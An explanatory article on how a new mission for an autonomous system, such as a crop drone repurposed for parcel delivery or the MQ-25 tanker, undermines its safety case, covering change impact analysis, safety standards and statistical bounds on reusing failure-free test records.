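# When an Autonomous System's Mission Changes: Effects on Safety Cases and Evaluations

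## What a safety case is and why it names a use

In 2012 Boeing began designing a drone for UCLASS, a US Navy competition for a carrier-based surveillance and strike aircraft. According to the defence news site TWZ, Boeing finished the airframe in 2014, put it into storage, and brought it out again after the Navy decided it wanted a tanker. In April 2019 the magazine Seapower reported that having a prototype would save eighteen months of development. The aircraft first flew later that year and became the first uncrewed aircraft to refuel another aircraft, according to Boeing's *Stingray prototype sails on USS Nimitz for America's 250th* (2026). The tanker that followed, the MQ-25 Stingray, is now approaching its first carrier tests, and Aviation Week's *Boeing, U.S. Navy Look To Future Of MQ-25 As Carrier Tests Loom* reports that further roles are already under consideration.

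Reusing an airframe for a new job can save a year and a half, but the reasons for believing it safe may no longer apply. The people who clear a strike drone worry about its weapons, while those who clear a tanker worry about the pilot refueling through a hose close behind it.

A system's *mission* is the job its owner intends it to do, including where, for whom and alongside whom it does it. A *change of use* happens when someone gives a system a different mission from the one assumed in its safety case or evaluation, whether or not they also alter the system.

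A *safety case* is an organised argument that draws on evidence to show why people can consider a system safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023), the British standard for military equipment, gives a definition that many other bodies follow with small variations. The argument must be "compelling, comprehensible and valid" and show that the system is "safe for a given application in a given environment". BSI's *safety case* (2023), an entry in the British standards body's vocabulary for automated vehicles, also includes both the application and the environment but changes "given" to "specific".

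### A small safety argument

Diemert and Weber (2022), in *Safety-Critical Adaptation in Self-Adaptive Systems*, describe a robot that delivers parcels along city sidewalks. Suppose its maker wants to support the *claim* that it will not roll into the road. The maker argues that the robot reliably finds the edge of the sidewalk and stops whenever it loses the edge. The *evidence* consists of records from a few hundred test runs in which the robot kept to the sidewalk, and from some trials in which it stopped when engineers covered its cameras. The argument also has a *context*, the conditions under which it should hold. Diemert and Weber imagine restricting the robot to fair-weather days and to chosen streets in one downtown core, where the sidewalks all look similar.

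A *hazard* is a condition that can lead to harm, in this case a robot with one wheel over the kerb. The *operating domain* is the set of conditions the maker intends the robot to work in, and how often each occurs. This robot's domain is dry sidewalks most days and wet leaves for a few weeks in autumn, and does not include snow. The *safe state* is what a system falls back to when something fails, which for this robot is standing still.

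In Diemert and Weber's example, the city then paints some of its kerbs bright red to keep cars from stopping there. Although the robot has not changed, it may no longer be able to tell where the sidewalk ends. The test records are still accurate, but they cover only unpainted kerbs, so they no longer support the claim for the painted ones.

The safe state also depends on the setting. Standing still is a safe fallback for a sidewalk robot because a stationary robot there is usually no worse than a nuisance. In a car, the same software would leave the vehicle stationary in a live lane, and a fixed-wing drone cannot stand still in flight.

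### Why "safe" needs a use and a setting

Tim Kelly, whose work at the University of York in the late 1990s gave safety cases their modern form, held that nobody can argue that a system is safe without considering the context in which it is used. The *Manual of Air System Safety Cases*, published by Britain's military air regulator, the Military Aviation Authority, adopts his view. The use matters because it affects the hazards, their likelihood and how much risk is worth taking.

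Diemert and Weber use safety researcher Nancy Leveson's definition of a hazard as a system state that leads to an accident when it meets particular worst-case conditions outside the system. Whether a state is hazardous therefore depends partly on the system's environment. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's standard, this means that a normal function that has been harmless can become dangerous in a new environment, even if no part breaks.

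The odds of harm change because exposure changes. A drone may lose its control link as often over open sea as over a town, but there are people underneath it only over the town.

The British standard defines "safe" as freedom from "unacceptable or intolerable" levels of harm but does not specify which levels are tolerable, so somebody has to decide. The Military Aviation Authority gives that decision to the person who answers for the risk, and expects them to weigh the risk against the purpose of the flight. They might accept a risk to evacuate wounded soldiers that they would reject for an air display.

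Many facts about a machine hold whatever it is used for. A wing breaks at a certain load, for example, and a piece of code never divides by zero. Such facts are probably the most portable evidence there is, but they concern strength and reliability, and engineers can reason about reliability one component at a time. Diemert and Weber point out that safety belongs to the whole system in its surroundings. Whether the wing is strong enough depends on the loads that the mission puts on it.

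Civil airlines come closest to avoiding the problem. The manufacturer, the maintenance firm and the airline each make a separate safety argument, and nobody has to combine them. The Military Aviation Authority thinks this works because commercial flying takes place in a stable setting that everybody involved understands. But according to the manual, few military aircraft spend their whole service life on one type of operation or in the environment the ministry bought them for.

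### Who writes a safety case and who checks it

Safety cases spread in response to accidents that fixed design rules had failed to prevent. The best-known British example is the 1988 explosion and fires on the Piper Alpha oil platform, which killed 167 people. Lord Cullen, who led the inquiry, wanted operators to demonstrate to themselves that their activities were safe, and offshore regulations requiring safety cases followed in 1992.

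In British defence, the contractor writes the safety case for the equipment it supplies, and an independent safety auditor from an outside organisation examines the work on the ministry's behalf. An accountable person then makes the final judgment on whether the risk to life is tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable. The equipment's operators may then need a second case covering any differences between their use and the use assumed at purchase. A typical military aircraft has a single case, which the official in charge of the acquisition programme owns during development and a senior commander owns in service. The Military Aviation Authority regulates both owners.

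Makers of driverless vehicles write their own safety cases. ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of car electronics, requires a safety case, and UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, prescribes what the case should contain. *I came, I saw, I certified* (Sivakumar, Belle and colleagues, 2024) reports that makers of such systems increasingly have to use safety cases to show regulators that they have complied with the standards.

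*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) proposes a similar division of labour for the most capable AI models. The developer writes the case, an independent third party reviews it, and the company's board or a regulator decides. The paper's sample case rests on an *inability argument*, the argument that a model is safe because it lacks the capability to cause the harm in question. The paper adds that the context will often be many people using the model in open-ended ways, which fits awkwardly with a method that requires a given application.

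Buhl and colleagues note that there is little hard evidence that safety cases prevent accidents. They also report critics' complaint that a case can give false assurance, because an adequate one is very hard to write and hard to review. A written case still has a more modest benefit when a system's use changes, because it states the old use as a premise that somebody can check against the new one.

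### What US military programmes use instead

Most US military programmes use hazard analysis, airworthiness clearance and test reports for much the same purpose as a safety case, but do not produce a document with that name.

Hazard analysis follows the US Department of Defense standard *System Safety* (MIL-STD-882E, 2012). Analysts look for hazards in the hardware, software and interfaces, and also in the intended use and operating environment. They rate each possible accident for severity and probability, and use a matrix to turn the two ratings into a risk level of low, medium, serious or high. Someone with the right authority must accept that risk before the programme exposes people to it.

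A made-up example shows how the mission affects the risk ratings. A drone worth $50,000 is likely to lose its control link and crash at some point in its life, so the probability is "occasional". Over an empty test range, the crash injures nobody and costs less than $100,000, so the severity is "negligible" and the risk is low. If the same drone flies over a town, a crash could kill someone, so the severity becomes "catastrophic". Most crashes would still miss everybody, so the analysts might lower the probability one step, to "remote". The risk is now "serious" on the matrix, and a representative of the users has to agree formally before anyone can accept it.

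Airworthiness clearance is formal permission for an aircraft in a particular configuration to fly within stated limits. Test reports record how the system performed. The most independent ones come from the Pentagon's Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which judges whether the armed services have tested their weapons adequately.

Diemert and Weber discuss industries in which the test results, analyses and inspection reports all exist but no document explains why they show that the system is safe. They call this an implicit safety case, and the label fits American practice fairly well. It becomes a problem when the mission changes. The hazard records list each hazard and its rating, but much of the reasoning that ties the evidence to the old mission may be known only to the people who did the work, some of whom will have left. The standard may also change. DeLuca and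 Vega (2024), two Pentagon engineering officials, reported in their presentation *MIL-STD-882E* that a working group had found 62 gaps in the standard and that a new revision was possible.

### Four things that can change

The mission, the operating domain, the system itself, or the people and equipment around it can change while the others stay the same. It is useful to distinguish these changes because they weaken different parts of the safety argument.

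The Military Aviation Authority's manual gives a worked example of a claim that aircrew are competent for the required tasks. The supporting argument is that they have trained for those tasks, practised them recently and passed periodic assessments, and the evidence includes course reports and logbooks. If a commander adds air-to-air refuelling to the tasks, the safety case needs new evidence of training, recent practice and assessment, even though the crew and aircraft are the same.

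The red kerbs changed the operating domain. Nobody at the robot's maker decided on this change, and they may not have heard of it.

A system change might be a new camera or a software update. Organisations are good at noticing these changes because parts and software versions are numbered. Sivakumar and colleagues note that, under ISO 26262, the safety case should reflect the impact of system changes.

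The people and equipment around a system are easier to overlook. Suppose a remote supervisor watches two delivery robots, and the company then gives the same supervisor twenty. The robots, streets and parcels have not changed, but a robot that stops for help now waits much longer, perhaps halfway across a junction.

In practice, these changes tend to happen together. Turning a strike drone into a tanker gives it a new job, adds refuelling equipment, and puts other aircraft close behind it. But a change of mission alone deserves special attention because it is the easiest to miss. The US standard calls for programme offices to watch for changes in missions and users as well as in hardware and software. The only way it suggests for safety staff to learn of these changes is by taking part in configuration control, the process that tracks the state of the equipment. A new mission for an unaltered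 aircraft may never go through that process. The British standard requires contractors to monitor the changes they can see, but their contract determines how much they see of the equipment in service.

When a system's use changes, its safety case needs a *change impact analysis*, which traces the claims and evidence that the change affects. The Military Aviation Authority asks the owner of an aircraft's safety case to check whether the existing argument holds in the new context. If it does, the owner can widen the context that the case covers. Otherwise, the owner has to add an argument, with new evidence, for whatever is different.

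### What kinds of evidence there are

A reviewer can go through a safety argument line by line to find which claims depend on the old use, but someone has to look at how systems behave to find out whether those claims are false in the new one.

*Operating evidence* is a record of use or testing in realistic conditions, which engineers usually count in hours, miles or scenarios without failure. According to Boeing's *The first operational carrier-based unmanned aircraft*, the tanker prototype logged about 125 flight hours, and its engineers used what they learned about the aerodynamics and from the flights more broadly to inform the software design. The aerodynamic findings would help in almost any role as long as the airframe stays the same, but what they learned about refuelling would not. Engineers call a component *proven in use* when a company argues that it is safe because it has already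 served long enough without dangerous failure. They can use statistics to quantify the value of such a record, but only after assuming how closely the new conditions resemble the old, and the result depends mostly on that assumption.

Programme records show what organisations did when they changed a system's job, and in what order. Officials write them mainly to account for money and time, so the safety reasoning is often missing. Accident inquiries examine causes in much more depth, but they exist only where something went wrong, so they can't be used to count the systems that were given a second job without trouble. Regulatory filings and road records for driverless vehicles include the uneventful miles. However, the companies choose where those miles are driven, and a record from easy streets is little evidence of how the vehicles would perform on hard ones.

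Experiments on AI models are the closest to a controlled test, because a researcher can change the use, keep the model fixed and measure the difference. However, a language model in a laboratory is very different from a tanker flying over the sea, so the results may not apply to it.

The UK Ministry of Defence requires contractors to provide diverse evidence, so that an error in one item does not undermine the whole argument. This works only if the items would fail for different reasons. If a thousand hours of flight and a thousand hours of simulation are based on the same wrong assumption about the mission, the simulation adds no evidence about whether that assumption is correct.

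## Argument analysis: how a new use breaks a safety argument

Safety engineers call a reason to doubt a claim a *defeater*. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote template safety arguments for Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, distinguish two kinds. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think a claim is false. An undercutting defeater weakens the support for a claim that may still be true. If a claim is false, engineers have to change the system or restrict its use, but if it has only lost its support, new tests may show that the system needs no change.

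A change of use can produce either kind in five main ways: a new hazard appears, the safe state stops being safe, rare conditions become common, an assumption about people or equipment no longer holds, or the evidence describes a different configuration of the system.

### A crop drone over a town

Suppose a company builds a small drone that photographs crops. Its safety case makes four claims: the fields below are empty, the drone lands on the spot if it loses its radio link, its operator can see it, and it has flown 500 hours without failure. The company then wins a contract to carry parcels over a nearby town, so it replaces the camera with a cargo box.

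A motor failure that would only damage the drone over an empty field could kill someone over a high street, so it now belongs on the list of hazards. The cargo box adds a new hazard, because a parcel can come loose in flight. Checking the old safety case line by line will not reveal this hazard, because the case never mentions parcels.

When the drone flew over wheat fields, landing where it was made sense if it lost its link. In town, it may land on a road or a school playground. The drone still lands as designed, and the tests of its landing are still valid, but landing can now endanger people on the ground.

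The link will also fail more often in town, where buildings block the signal. Suppose it dropped five times during the 500 survey hours, once every 100 hours. The drone landed properly each time, so the company counted none of these as failures. Suppose that in town the link drops once every five hours. A parcel service that flies 2,000 hours a year would have 20 unplanned landings a year at the old rate and 400 at the new one. If one landing in a hundred endangers somebody, that is four dangerous landings a year instead of one every five years.

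The survey operator stood at the edge of the field and could bring the drone down if a helicopter came over low. The parcel operator may be just as well trained, but watches eight drones on a screen in an office and can't see the sky. The radio equipment has a similar problem, because the original safety case assumed a clear line between the drone and a ground antenna, which parcel flights may not have.

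Finally, the drone flew its 500 hours with a light camera. With a loaded cargo box, its motors run hotter and its battery drains sooner. The flight log therefore covers a different configuration, although the heavier drone may be equally reliable. How strongly the old hours support a reliability claim about the loaded drone is a statistical question.

The company needs a new claim, with new evidence, in place of each old one.

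| Claim over the fields | Claim needed over the town | Evidence that could support it |
|---|---|---|
| The fields below are empty | Few people are under the route, and a falling drone or parcel is unlikely to kill them | Counts of people by time of day; drop tests |
| The drone lands where it is when it loses its link | The drone can always reach a cleared landing site without its link | Link-loss trials; battery reserve calculations |
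| The operator can see the drone | The drone or its remote operator detects other aircraft in time | Encounter trials with the operator watching all eight drones |
| It has flown 500 hours without failure | The parcel version is reliable in town conditions | New flights with a full load; old records for unchanged parts |

These problems make each other worse. More frequent link losses would matter less if the drone had somewhere safe to land, and a bad landing site would matter less if someone nearby could warn people away. A reviewer who considers one claim at a time could judge each change tolerable and miss the combined risk.

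### Tracing a change through the argument

The standard method of change impact analysis comes from *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance* (2001), by the York researchers Kelly and McDermid. They drew on discussions with safety engineers at Rolls-Royce and found, among other problems, that engineers fail to recognise which changes matter. Their first example is "a minor operational role change", which can look innocuous but significantly affect the safety argument.

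Their method relies on Goal Structuring Notation, a way of drawing a safety argument as a diagram. Claims are in boxes, with the broadest at the top. Arrows lead from each claim to the narrower claims that support it, and eventually to the evidence. Boxes at the side give the context.

The analysis has five steps, of which the first three assess the damage and the last two repair it.

1. **Recognise the challenge.** Somebody has to notice that the world no longer matches the safety case. This is harder than it sounds because some changes happen without any decision. Kelly and McDermid give the example of a warning buzzer in a train cab. The safety argument assumes that drivers respond to it, but if it sounds too often they may learn to cancel it by reflex.
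2. **Find it in the diagram.** The engineer marks the requirement, evidence or context that the change contradicts. For the parcel drone, this includes the context box that reads "unpopulated farmland".
3. **Trace the effects.** Doubt about a piece of evidence spreads upward to the claims that rest on it. Doubt about context also spreads downward, because every claim below inherits the context.
4. **Choose a repair.** The engineer can weaken the requirement, restrict the context or find more evidence. A design change is also possible.
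5. **Rebuild the argument.** The engineer starts with the highest damaged claim and works down until every claim connects to evidence again.

The third step shows why a change of use undermines so much of a safety argument. Kelly and McDermid's worked example concerns a nuclear reactor's control system, which must respond within 5 seconds. An analysis of the code gives a worst case of 2.7 seconds, and the longest time in tests is 2.4 seconds. Engineers then find a flaw in the software tool used for the analysis. This undermines one piece of evidence, but the effect doesn't spread far up the argument, because the tests still support the response-time claim with plenty of margin. The engineers can correct the tool and run the analysis again.

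"Unpopulated farmland", by contrast, is context for the drone's top claim, so once the engineer crosses it out, everything in the diagram needs to be rechecked. Kelly and McDermid describe their rules as pessimistic because the rules identify what a change might affect, and an engineer must decide what it does affect. The claim that the drone's frame is strong enough probably still holds if the load stays within the frame's design limits, but the link-loss argument does not.

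Fixing one part of a safety argument can weaken another. Suppose the company adds a parachute so that a falling drone does less harm. The added weight shortens the flight time, which weakens the claim that the drone can always reach a landing site. The engineer therefore has to analyze the parachute in the same way as the original change.

Kelly and McDermid also recommend writing down why an engineer judged that a change had no effect on a claim. When the use changes again, the next reviewer can check whether that reason still holds. For example, if the engineer wrote "The frame is strong enough because the parcels weigh less than 2 kg", the reviewer would know to check the parcels' weight when the company starts delivering paint.

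### Flagging out-of-date evidence

Tracing changes by hand is slow. *An Approach to Maintaining Safety Case Evidence After A System Change* (Jaradat and Graydon, 2014) proposes automating part of it. Each piece of evidence would carry a version number and a manifest listing the inputs used to produce it and their versions. If an analysis used version 1.0 of a design and the current design is version 1.1, a program can flag the analysis as out of date. Programmers have long used a similar technique to find which parts of a program need rebuilding after an edit.

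The example is software that estimates how much fuel a heavy vehicle has left. The estimate matters for safety because the engine also powers the steering and brakes. The developers merge two of the software's five tasks and update the design's version number. The program then flags an earlier check for one type of software fault to be repeated, because that check used the old design. With fuller records, the program could also follow indirect links, such as from a component's life test to a failure analysis that used the result.

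Jaradat and Graydon had not built or tested the method when they described it. As described, it handles a change of use only if someone has recorded the use in a document with a version number. Suppose the drone company keeps a written description of its operating area, and the link-loss analysis lists that description as an input. If the company replaced "farmland" with "town" in the description, the program would flag the analysis. But if the manifest for the 500-hour flight log lists only the airframe and software, the program would flag the log because of the new cargo box, not because of the town. If the company had kept the old configuration and only flown it somewhere else, the program would have flagged nothing.

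### What these methods catch and what they miss

Automated methods are good at finding evidence that depends on a changed part or document, but they also raise many false alarms. *Safety Case Maintenance* (Cârlan, Gallina and Soima) reviewed 65 papers from 2000 to 2020 describing 26 methods, and found that most of the methods could flag unaffected items. Fifteen found only the items that a change touched directly and did not trace its effects through the rest of the argument.

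None of the 26 dealt with a change to an assumption about the operating context, so an engineer had to check every part of the argument that depended on it by hand. This gap is serious for anyone changing a system's use, because under Kelly and McDermid's rules a change to such an assumption does the most damage. The review covers nothing after 2020, and later work has made the analysis more precise. *Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines* (2025) formally defines the meaning of each part of the argument, so software can check more of it. It also describes an earlier method that sorts the parts into those to reuse, recheck or revise.

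Better software does not help with assumptions that nobody wrote down. Kelly and McDermid found that many safety cases left their context and assumptions implicit, so engineers had to do "detective work" to see what a change affected.

The crop drone uses a small downward-facing camera to judge its height as it lands, and the camera needs daylight. The safety case therefore depends on an assumption of this kind, that the drone flies only by day. Nobody wrote it down, because nobody photographs crops in the dark. Parcel customers, however, want deliveries on winter evenings. Because the assumption is unwritten, an impact analysis has no box to cross out and a version checker has no document to compare. *Software Engineers' Information Seeking Behavior in Change Impact Analysis* (Borg, Alégroth and Runeson, 2017) describes engineers searching databases of code, requirements, designs and test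 specifications. The daylight assumption might not appear in any of them.

People have a better chance of finding it. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest building a counter-case, an argument that tries to refute the claim under review. They also held two workshops where outside specialists looked for defeaters in their templates. For a change of use, it would help to ask the specialists what the old job prevented the system from doing. Someone who has flown crop surveys might immediately answer "flying at night". But the method depends on having that person in the room, and no one can know when the list of defeaters is complete.

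### How engineers update safety cases in practice

*An Industrial Survey of Safety Evidence Change Impact Analysis Practice* (de la Vara, Borg and colleagues, 2016) is the largest survey on the subject, with 97 respondents from 16 industries and 28 countries. Changes of use were fairly common. Of the 84 respondents who answered the relevant question, 50 had analysed the impact of recertifying an existing system for a different operational context, and 34 had done so for a different application domain.

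Engineers did much of this work by hand. Of 72 respondents, 49 used no automation when assumptions or operating conditions changed, the highest share for any of the 14 types of evidence in the survey. For source code, 23 of 73 used none. Engineers therefore had the least software support for the changes that matter most when a system is put to a new use.

The survey also raises doubts about whether engineers update the safety case itself. Of 73 respondents, 21 said that changes to other evidence had affected the safety case in few projects or none. This could be because engineers finish most changes before they write the safety case, or because the changes don't affect the argument. But de la Vara and colleagues think many practitioners may not be managing changes to their safety cases adequately. The survey cannot settle this, since it relied on respondents' memories and did not include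 an inspection of their safety cases. Respondents with more experience reported these difficulties almost as often as newcomers did, so hiring experienced engineers may not be enough to solve this.

For a smaller study, *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024) interviewed 19 people from their professional networks. The most common ways of deciding whether to believe a safety case were peer review, looking for defeaters and comparing the case with a checklist. Participants were wary of methods that express confidence as a number, and said that extra work and poor guidance discouraged them from using formal methods of assessment. The sample is too small to represent the industry, but the interviews suggest that finding an unwritten assumption depends mainly on who reviews the case and what they think to ask.

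### What the rules require when the use changes

Of the current rules, UL 4600, the standard for autonomous products, addresses a change of use most directly. According to Cârlan and colleagues, it requires developers to analyse the impact of any change in the intended operating environment and then update the safety case, even if the product stays the same. Neither UL 4600 nor ISO 26262, the car electronics standard, gives a concrete technique for doing so.

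UL 4600 also requires monitoring after release. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) explains how this works. A safety performance indicator is a measurement with a threshold, tied to a claim in the safety case. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is false. The drone company might claim that the link fails no more than once in 50 flight hours, and a few days of flights over the town would show that this was wrong. Developers must also consider whether a software update requires different indicators.

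Monitoring can reveal an assumption that every reviewer missed, but only once the system is already in use over people. Ratiu and colleagues point out that a large safety case has too many claims to monitor all of them, and that a claim can be false while its indicator shows no problem. An indicator chosen for the old job may also measure the wrong thing. For example, the survey drone's count of successful landings would be high in town even if half of those landings were in the road.

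The proven-in-use rules apply to components rather than whole products. IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronic systems, allows a developer to rely on a component's service history if the component has a clearly specified function and the record covers the same configuration. The earlier conditions of use must be the same as the new ones or sufficiently close, and the developer has to analyse any differences and test where necessary. These conditions include the environment, the component's functions and its operators, so a new mission can disqualify a record even when the hardware is identical.

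ISO 26262 has a similar rule for cars and also sets a minimum amount of service. For the most safety-critical functions, it usually requires about 1.2 billion hours without a relevant incident. A fleet of a million cars, each driven 400 hours a year, would take three years to reach that. The drone's 500 hours would be far too few under such a rule, even if it had flown all of them over the town. For most new autonomous systems, a proven-in-use argument can therefore cover mass-produced parts, such as a motor controller, but not the whole system.

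The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 governs autonomy in weapons. The original version, *DoDD 3000.09* (Department of Defense, 2012), requires a weapon to go through verification and testing again if it changes after its operational tests. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023), an official announcement of the current version, describes the core of the policy as unchanged, but the update addresses changes of use more explicitly. Senior officials must review an approved autonomous weapon again if its intended missions, environments or targets come to differ substantially from those originally approved. The directive does not cover unarmed platforms, so it would not apply to a parcel drone or a tanker.

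This rule is strong on paper, since a new mission alone can trigger a review, but it is less clear how often it will apply. Human Rights Watch (2023) objects that senior officials can waive the review in cases of urgent military need, which is also when commanders are most likely to improvise a new role for a weapon. It also quotes a Pentagon spokesperson who said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to go through the review. According to Scharre (2023), an analyst at the Center for a New American Security, the update created a working group that helps decide which weapons need approval. Its job is not easy because, according to Tan (2026) in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, there is still no agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means.

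Under all of these rules, somebody has to judge whether the new use differs enough to matter. That person often works for the organisation that wants the new use, and calling the change minor saves a great deal of work.

### The cost of starting again

The obvious objection to strict rules is that nobody can afford to redo a safety case every time a system gets a new job. In 1997, Wilson, Kelly and McDermid warned in *Safety Case Development* that safety cases were becoming "increasingly costly to produce". Sivakumar and colleagues cite a 200-page preliminary safety case for airport surface surveillance, which they expected to grow. Cârlan and colleagues repeat an estimate that changing one line of avionics code costs about $1 million and takes about a year, but the estimate comes from a software security company's website and is a rough indication at best.

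The need to recertify can also make systems less safe. De la Vara and colleagues report that it is one of the main things that discourage companies from modifying their systems. If a small improvement means a year of paperwork, a company may leave a known weakness unfixed. It may also describe a new mission as a continuation of the old one to avoid recertifying.

The usual response is to build the safety case in modules, so that engineers have to redo only some of them. Each module contains the argument for one part of the system and a *contract*, which lists what the module guarantees and what it assumes about everything else. When the use changes, engineers check the contracts against the new conditions and can keep the argument in any module whose assumptions still hold.

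Suppose the drone's airframe module guarantees that the frame will not break as long as the drone weighs less than 8 kg and gusts stay below 12 metres per second. The parcel version weighs 7.4 kg, so the weight assumption holds. But wind speeds up between tall buildings, and the company measures gusts of 15 metres per second on one street. The engineers can repeat the gust analysis, or route the drone around that street, without re-examining the rest of the module.

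Software can reduce the work further. *Towards Continuous Assurance Case Creation for ADS with the Evidential Tool Bus* (2024) describes a tool for automated driving systems that finds the part of a safety case affected by a change. It reruns the checks that the change affects directly, and if their results stay the same, it may skip the checks that depend on them. Safety margins have a similar effect. Kelly and McDermid compare a margin to a car's crumple zone, because it absorbs a change before the change reaches the claims above. A frame that could withstand gusts of 20 metres per second would have made the windy street irrelevant.

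Modules work best for changes their designers expected. Jaradat and Graydon describe structuring an argument to contain the impact of *predicted* changes, but often nobody predicted the new mission. A contract can include only the assumptions that someone thought of, so checking every contract in the drone's safety case would not reveal the daylight problem. And because safety is a property of the whole system, some effects cross the boundaries between modules. The cargo box satisfies the airframe's weight limit but drains the battery faster, which reduces the number of landing sites the drone can reach.

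The modular reply therefore answers much of the objection about cost, mainly because engineers don't have to repeat tests and calculations on parts that haven't changed. It saves much less work on claims about people and places, which are the most likely to fail in a new role. Engineers also can't update the hazard analysis by checking contracts, because a new hazard such as a falling parcel has no module yet. They need to review the whole mission again for anything that could hurt someone, which for a small drone probably costs far less than repeating 500 hours of flight.

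## Statistics: how much operating evidence carries over

The parcel company would like to count some of the drone's 500 failure-free survey hours as safety evidence. If the job stayed the same, engineers could apply a common rule of thumb. After *n* trials without a failure, they can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*, because a system with a higher rate would get through all *n* trials less than 5% of the time. For 500 hours, that limit is about one failure every 167 hours, or 12 a year in a service that flies 2,000 hours annually. The record was therefore fairly weak evidence even for photographing crops, and it is weaker for flying in town.

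### Why a failure rate needs an operating domain

Engineers who test driverless vehicles often count scenarios instead of hours. A scenario is a short piece of driving, such as turning left across traffic in the rain. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) defines a vehicle's failure rate as the probability that it fails in a random scenario from its real use. This rate is the average of the failure rates for each type of scenario, weighted by that type's share of use.

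Suppose a vehicle fails in one in a million easy scenarios and one in 10,000 hard ones. If 1% of its scenarios are hard, it fails about twice per million scenarios overall. If 20% are hard, the same vehicle fails about 21 times per million. A failure rate therefore describes a system in a particular operating domain, not the system alone.

In practice, nobody knows the failure rate for each type of scenario. A good system may have had no failures in testing, so engineers have only a count of scenarios completed without failure and must work out what that count implies when the mix of scenarios changes.

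### How the bound grows when hard scenarios become common

Suppose the vehicle has completed 150,000 scenarios, 1% of them hard, without failure. The 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 3/150,000, or 2 in 100,000. Its owner then gives it a job in which 20% of scenarios are hard.

In the worst case, all of the vehicle's failures happen in hard scenarios. It has completed only 1,500 of those, so its failure rate in them could be as high as 3/1,500, or 1 in 500. When hard scenarios were 1% of use, that meant at most 2 failures per 100,000 scenarios overall, which matches the original bound. At 20% of use, the bound is 20 times higher, at 40 per 100,000.

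Bishop and Povyakalo (2017), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, derived the general rule. They were working on the systems that shut down nuclear reactors, which have to respond to several kinds of emergency whose frequencies are uncertain. In their formula, *pᵢ* is the share of the new use that scenario type *i* makes up, and *nᵢ* is the number of clean tests of that type:

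bound = ln(1/α) × the largest value of *pᵢ*/*nᵢ*

For 95% confidence, α is 0.05 and ln(1/α) is about 3. To prove the result, let *qᵢ* be the unknown failure rate for type *i*. The probability of a clean record is then at most exp(−Σ*qᵢnᵢ*). For that probability to be at least 5%, Σ*qᵢnᵢ* can't exceed about 3. Each type adds *qᵢnᵢ* to this sum and *qᵢpᵢ* to the overall failure rate, so the overall rate is highest when the type with the most use per test, here the hard scenarios, accounts for the entire sum. The result is slightly pessimistic, and it works best when that type has had at least a few tests.

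When the test mix matches real use, the formula reduces to 3/*n*. Otherwise, the bound is multiplied by the largest ratio of new frequency to old frequency. Bishop and Povyakalo also express this as a number of relevant tests. In the vehicle example, dividing 150,000 by 20 gives 7,500 relevant tests, made up of all 1,500 hard scenarios but only 6,000 of the 148,500 easy ones.

However, the owner doesn't have to start again. Another 28,500 clean hard scenarios, less than a fifth of the original test programme, would bring the bound back down to 2 in 100,000.

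Rare types of demand matter most because a small absolute change in their share of use can be a large relative change. In Bishop and Povyakalo's example, a system passes 3,000 tests across five types of demand, but only six are of the rarest type. If that type's share of use rises by ten percentage points, the bound becomes about 40 times higher. If the engineers add 300 tests of the rarest type, the bound grows by a factor of at most 2.3 when any one type's share rises by the same amount. With 300 extra tests of every type, it does not grow.

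The formula gives no bound for a type of scenario that never occurred in the old use, because it would divide by zero tests. Suppose 5% of the new use is in snow and the vehicle has never driven in snow. It might fail in every snowy scenario, so the bound on its overall failure rate can't be lower than 5%, even after a billion scenarios without failure on dry roads. The crop drone's record has a similar gap for night flights. Unwritten assumptions often correspond to untested types of scenario.

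### What has to stay the same

The frequency-ratio bound assumes that the failure rate within each type stays the same after the move and that only the mix of types may change.

A broad label can hide a violation of this assumption. If the old "rain" scenarios were mostly drizzle and the new ones are mostly downpours, the failure rate in rain may be higher even though the label is the same. *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021) discusses a test environment that avoids this problem by keeping the distribution of situations within each type the same as in real use.

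Narrower types make the assumption more believable, but they leave fewer tests of each type. Suppose the engineers divide the 1,500 hard scenarios into ten kinds with 150 tests each, and all the hard scenarios in the new job are of one kind. The bound becomes 3 × 0.20/150, or 4 in 1,000, which is ten times higher than before. The evidence looked stronger under the broad label because the engineers were assuming that success in one kind of hard scenario implied success in the others.

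Changes to the system also violate the assumption. The drone's cargo box affects every type of scenario, so reweighting the survey hours can't correct for it. The company would need a separate argument that the heavier drone fails no more often than the drone did without the box.

The calculation also requires a log that records the type of each scenario, not just total hours or miles. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) studies a related problem, in which a log counts failures without recording their type. Its example is a safety monitor that can either brake unnecessarily or fail to brake when it should. The paper finds that such data can lead to "dangerously optimistic" conclusions, even when assessors try to use it cautiously. The crop drone's log has this problem too, because the company counted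 every landing after a lost link as a success.

### Combining test records with prior beliefs

The frequency-ratio bound uses only the test record, but engineers usually know more. For example, they may have verified a simple emergency-stop system or built similar vehicles before. Bayesian statistics can include this knowledge in a *prior*, which describes how likely each possible failure rate seemed before the tests. The test results are then used to update the prior.

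When there have been no failures, the result of a Bayesian analysis depends heavily on the prior, and few engineers can justify a complete one. An engineer might have good reasons to be 90% sure that a vehicle meets its safety target, but no idea how to divide the other 10% among the worse failure rates.

*Conservative Bayesian inference* avoids this by requiring only the beliefs that the engineer can defend. It uses these beliefs as constraints on the prior and reports the lowest confidence given by any prior that satisfies them.

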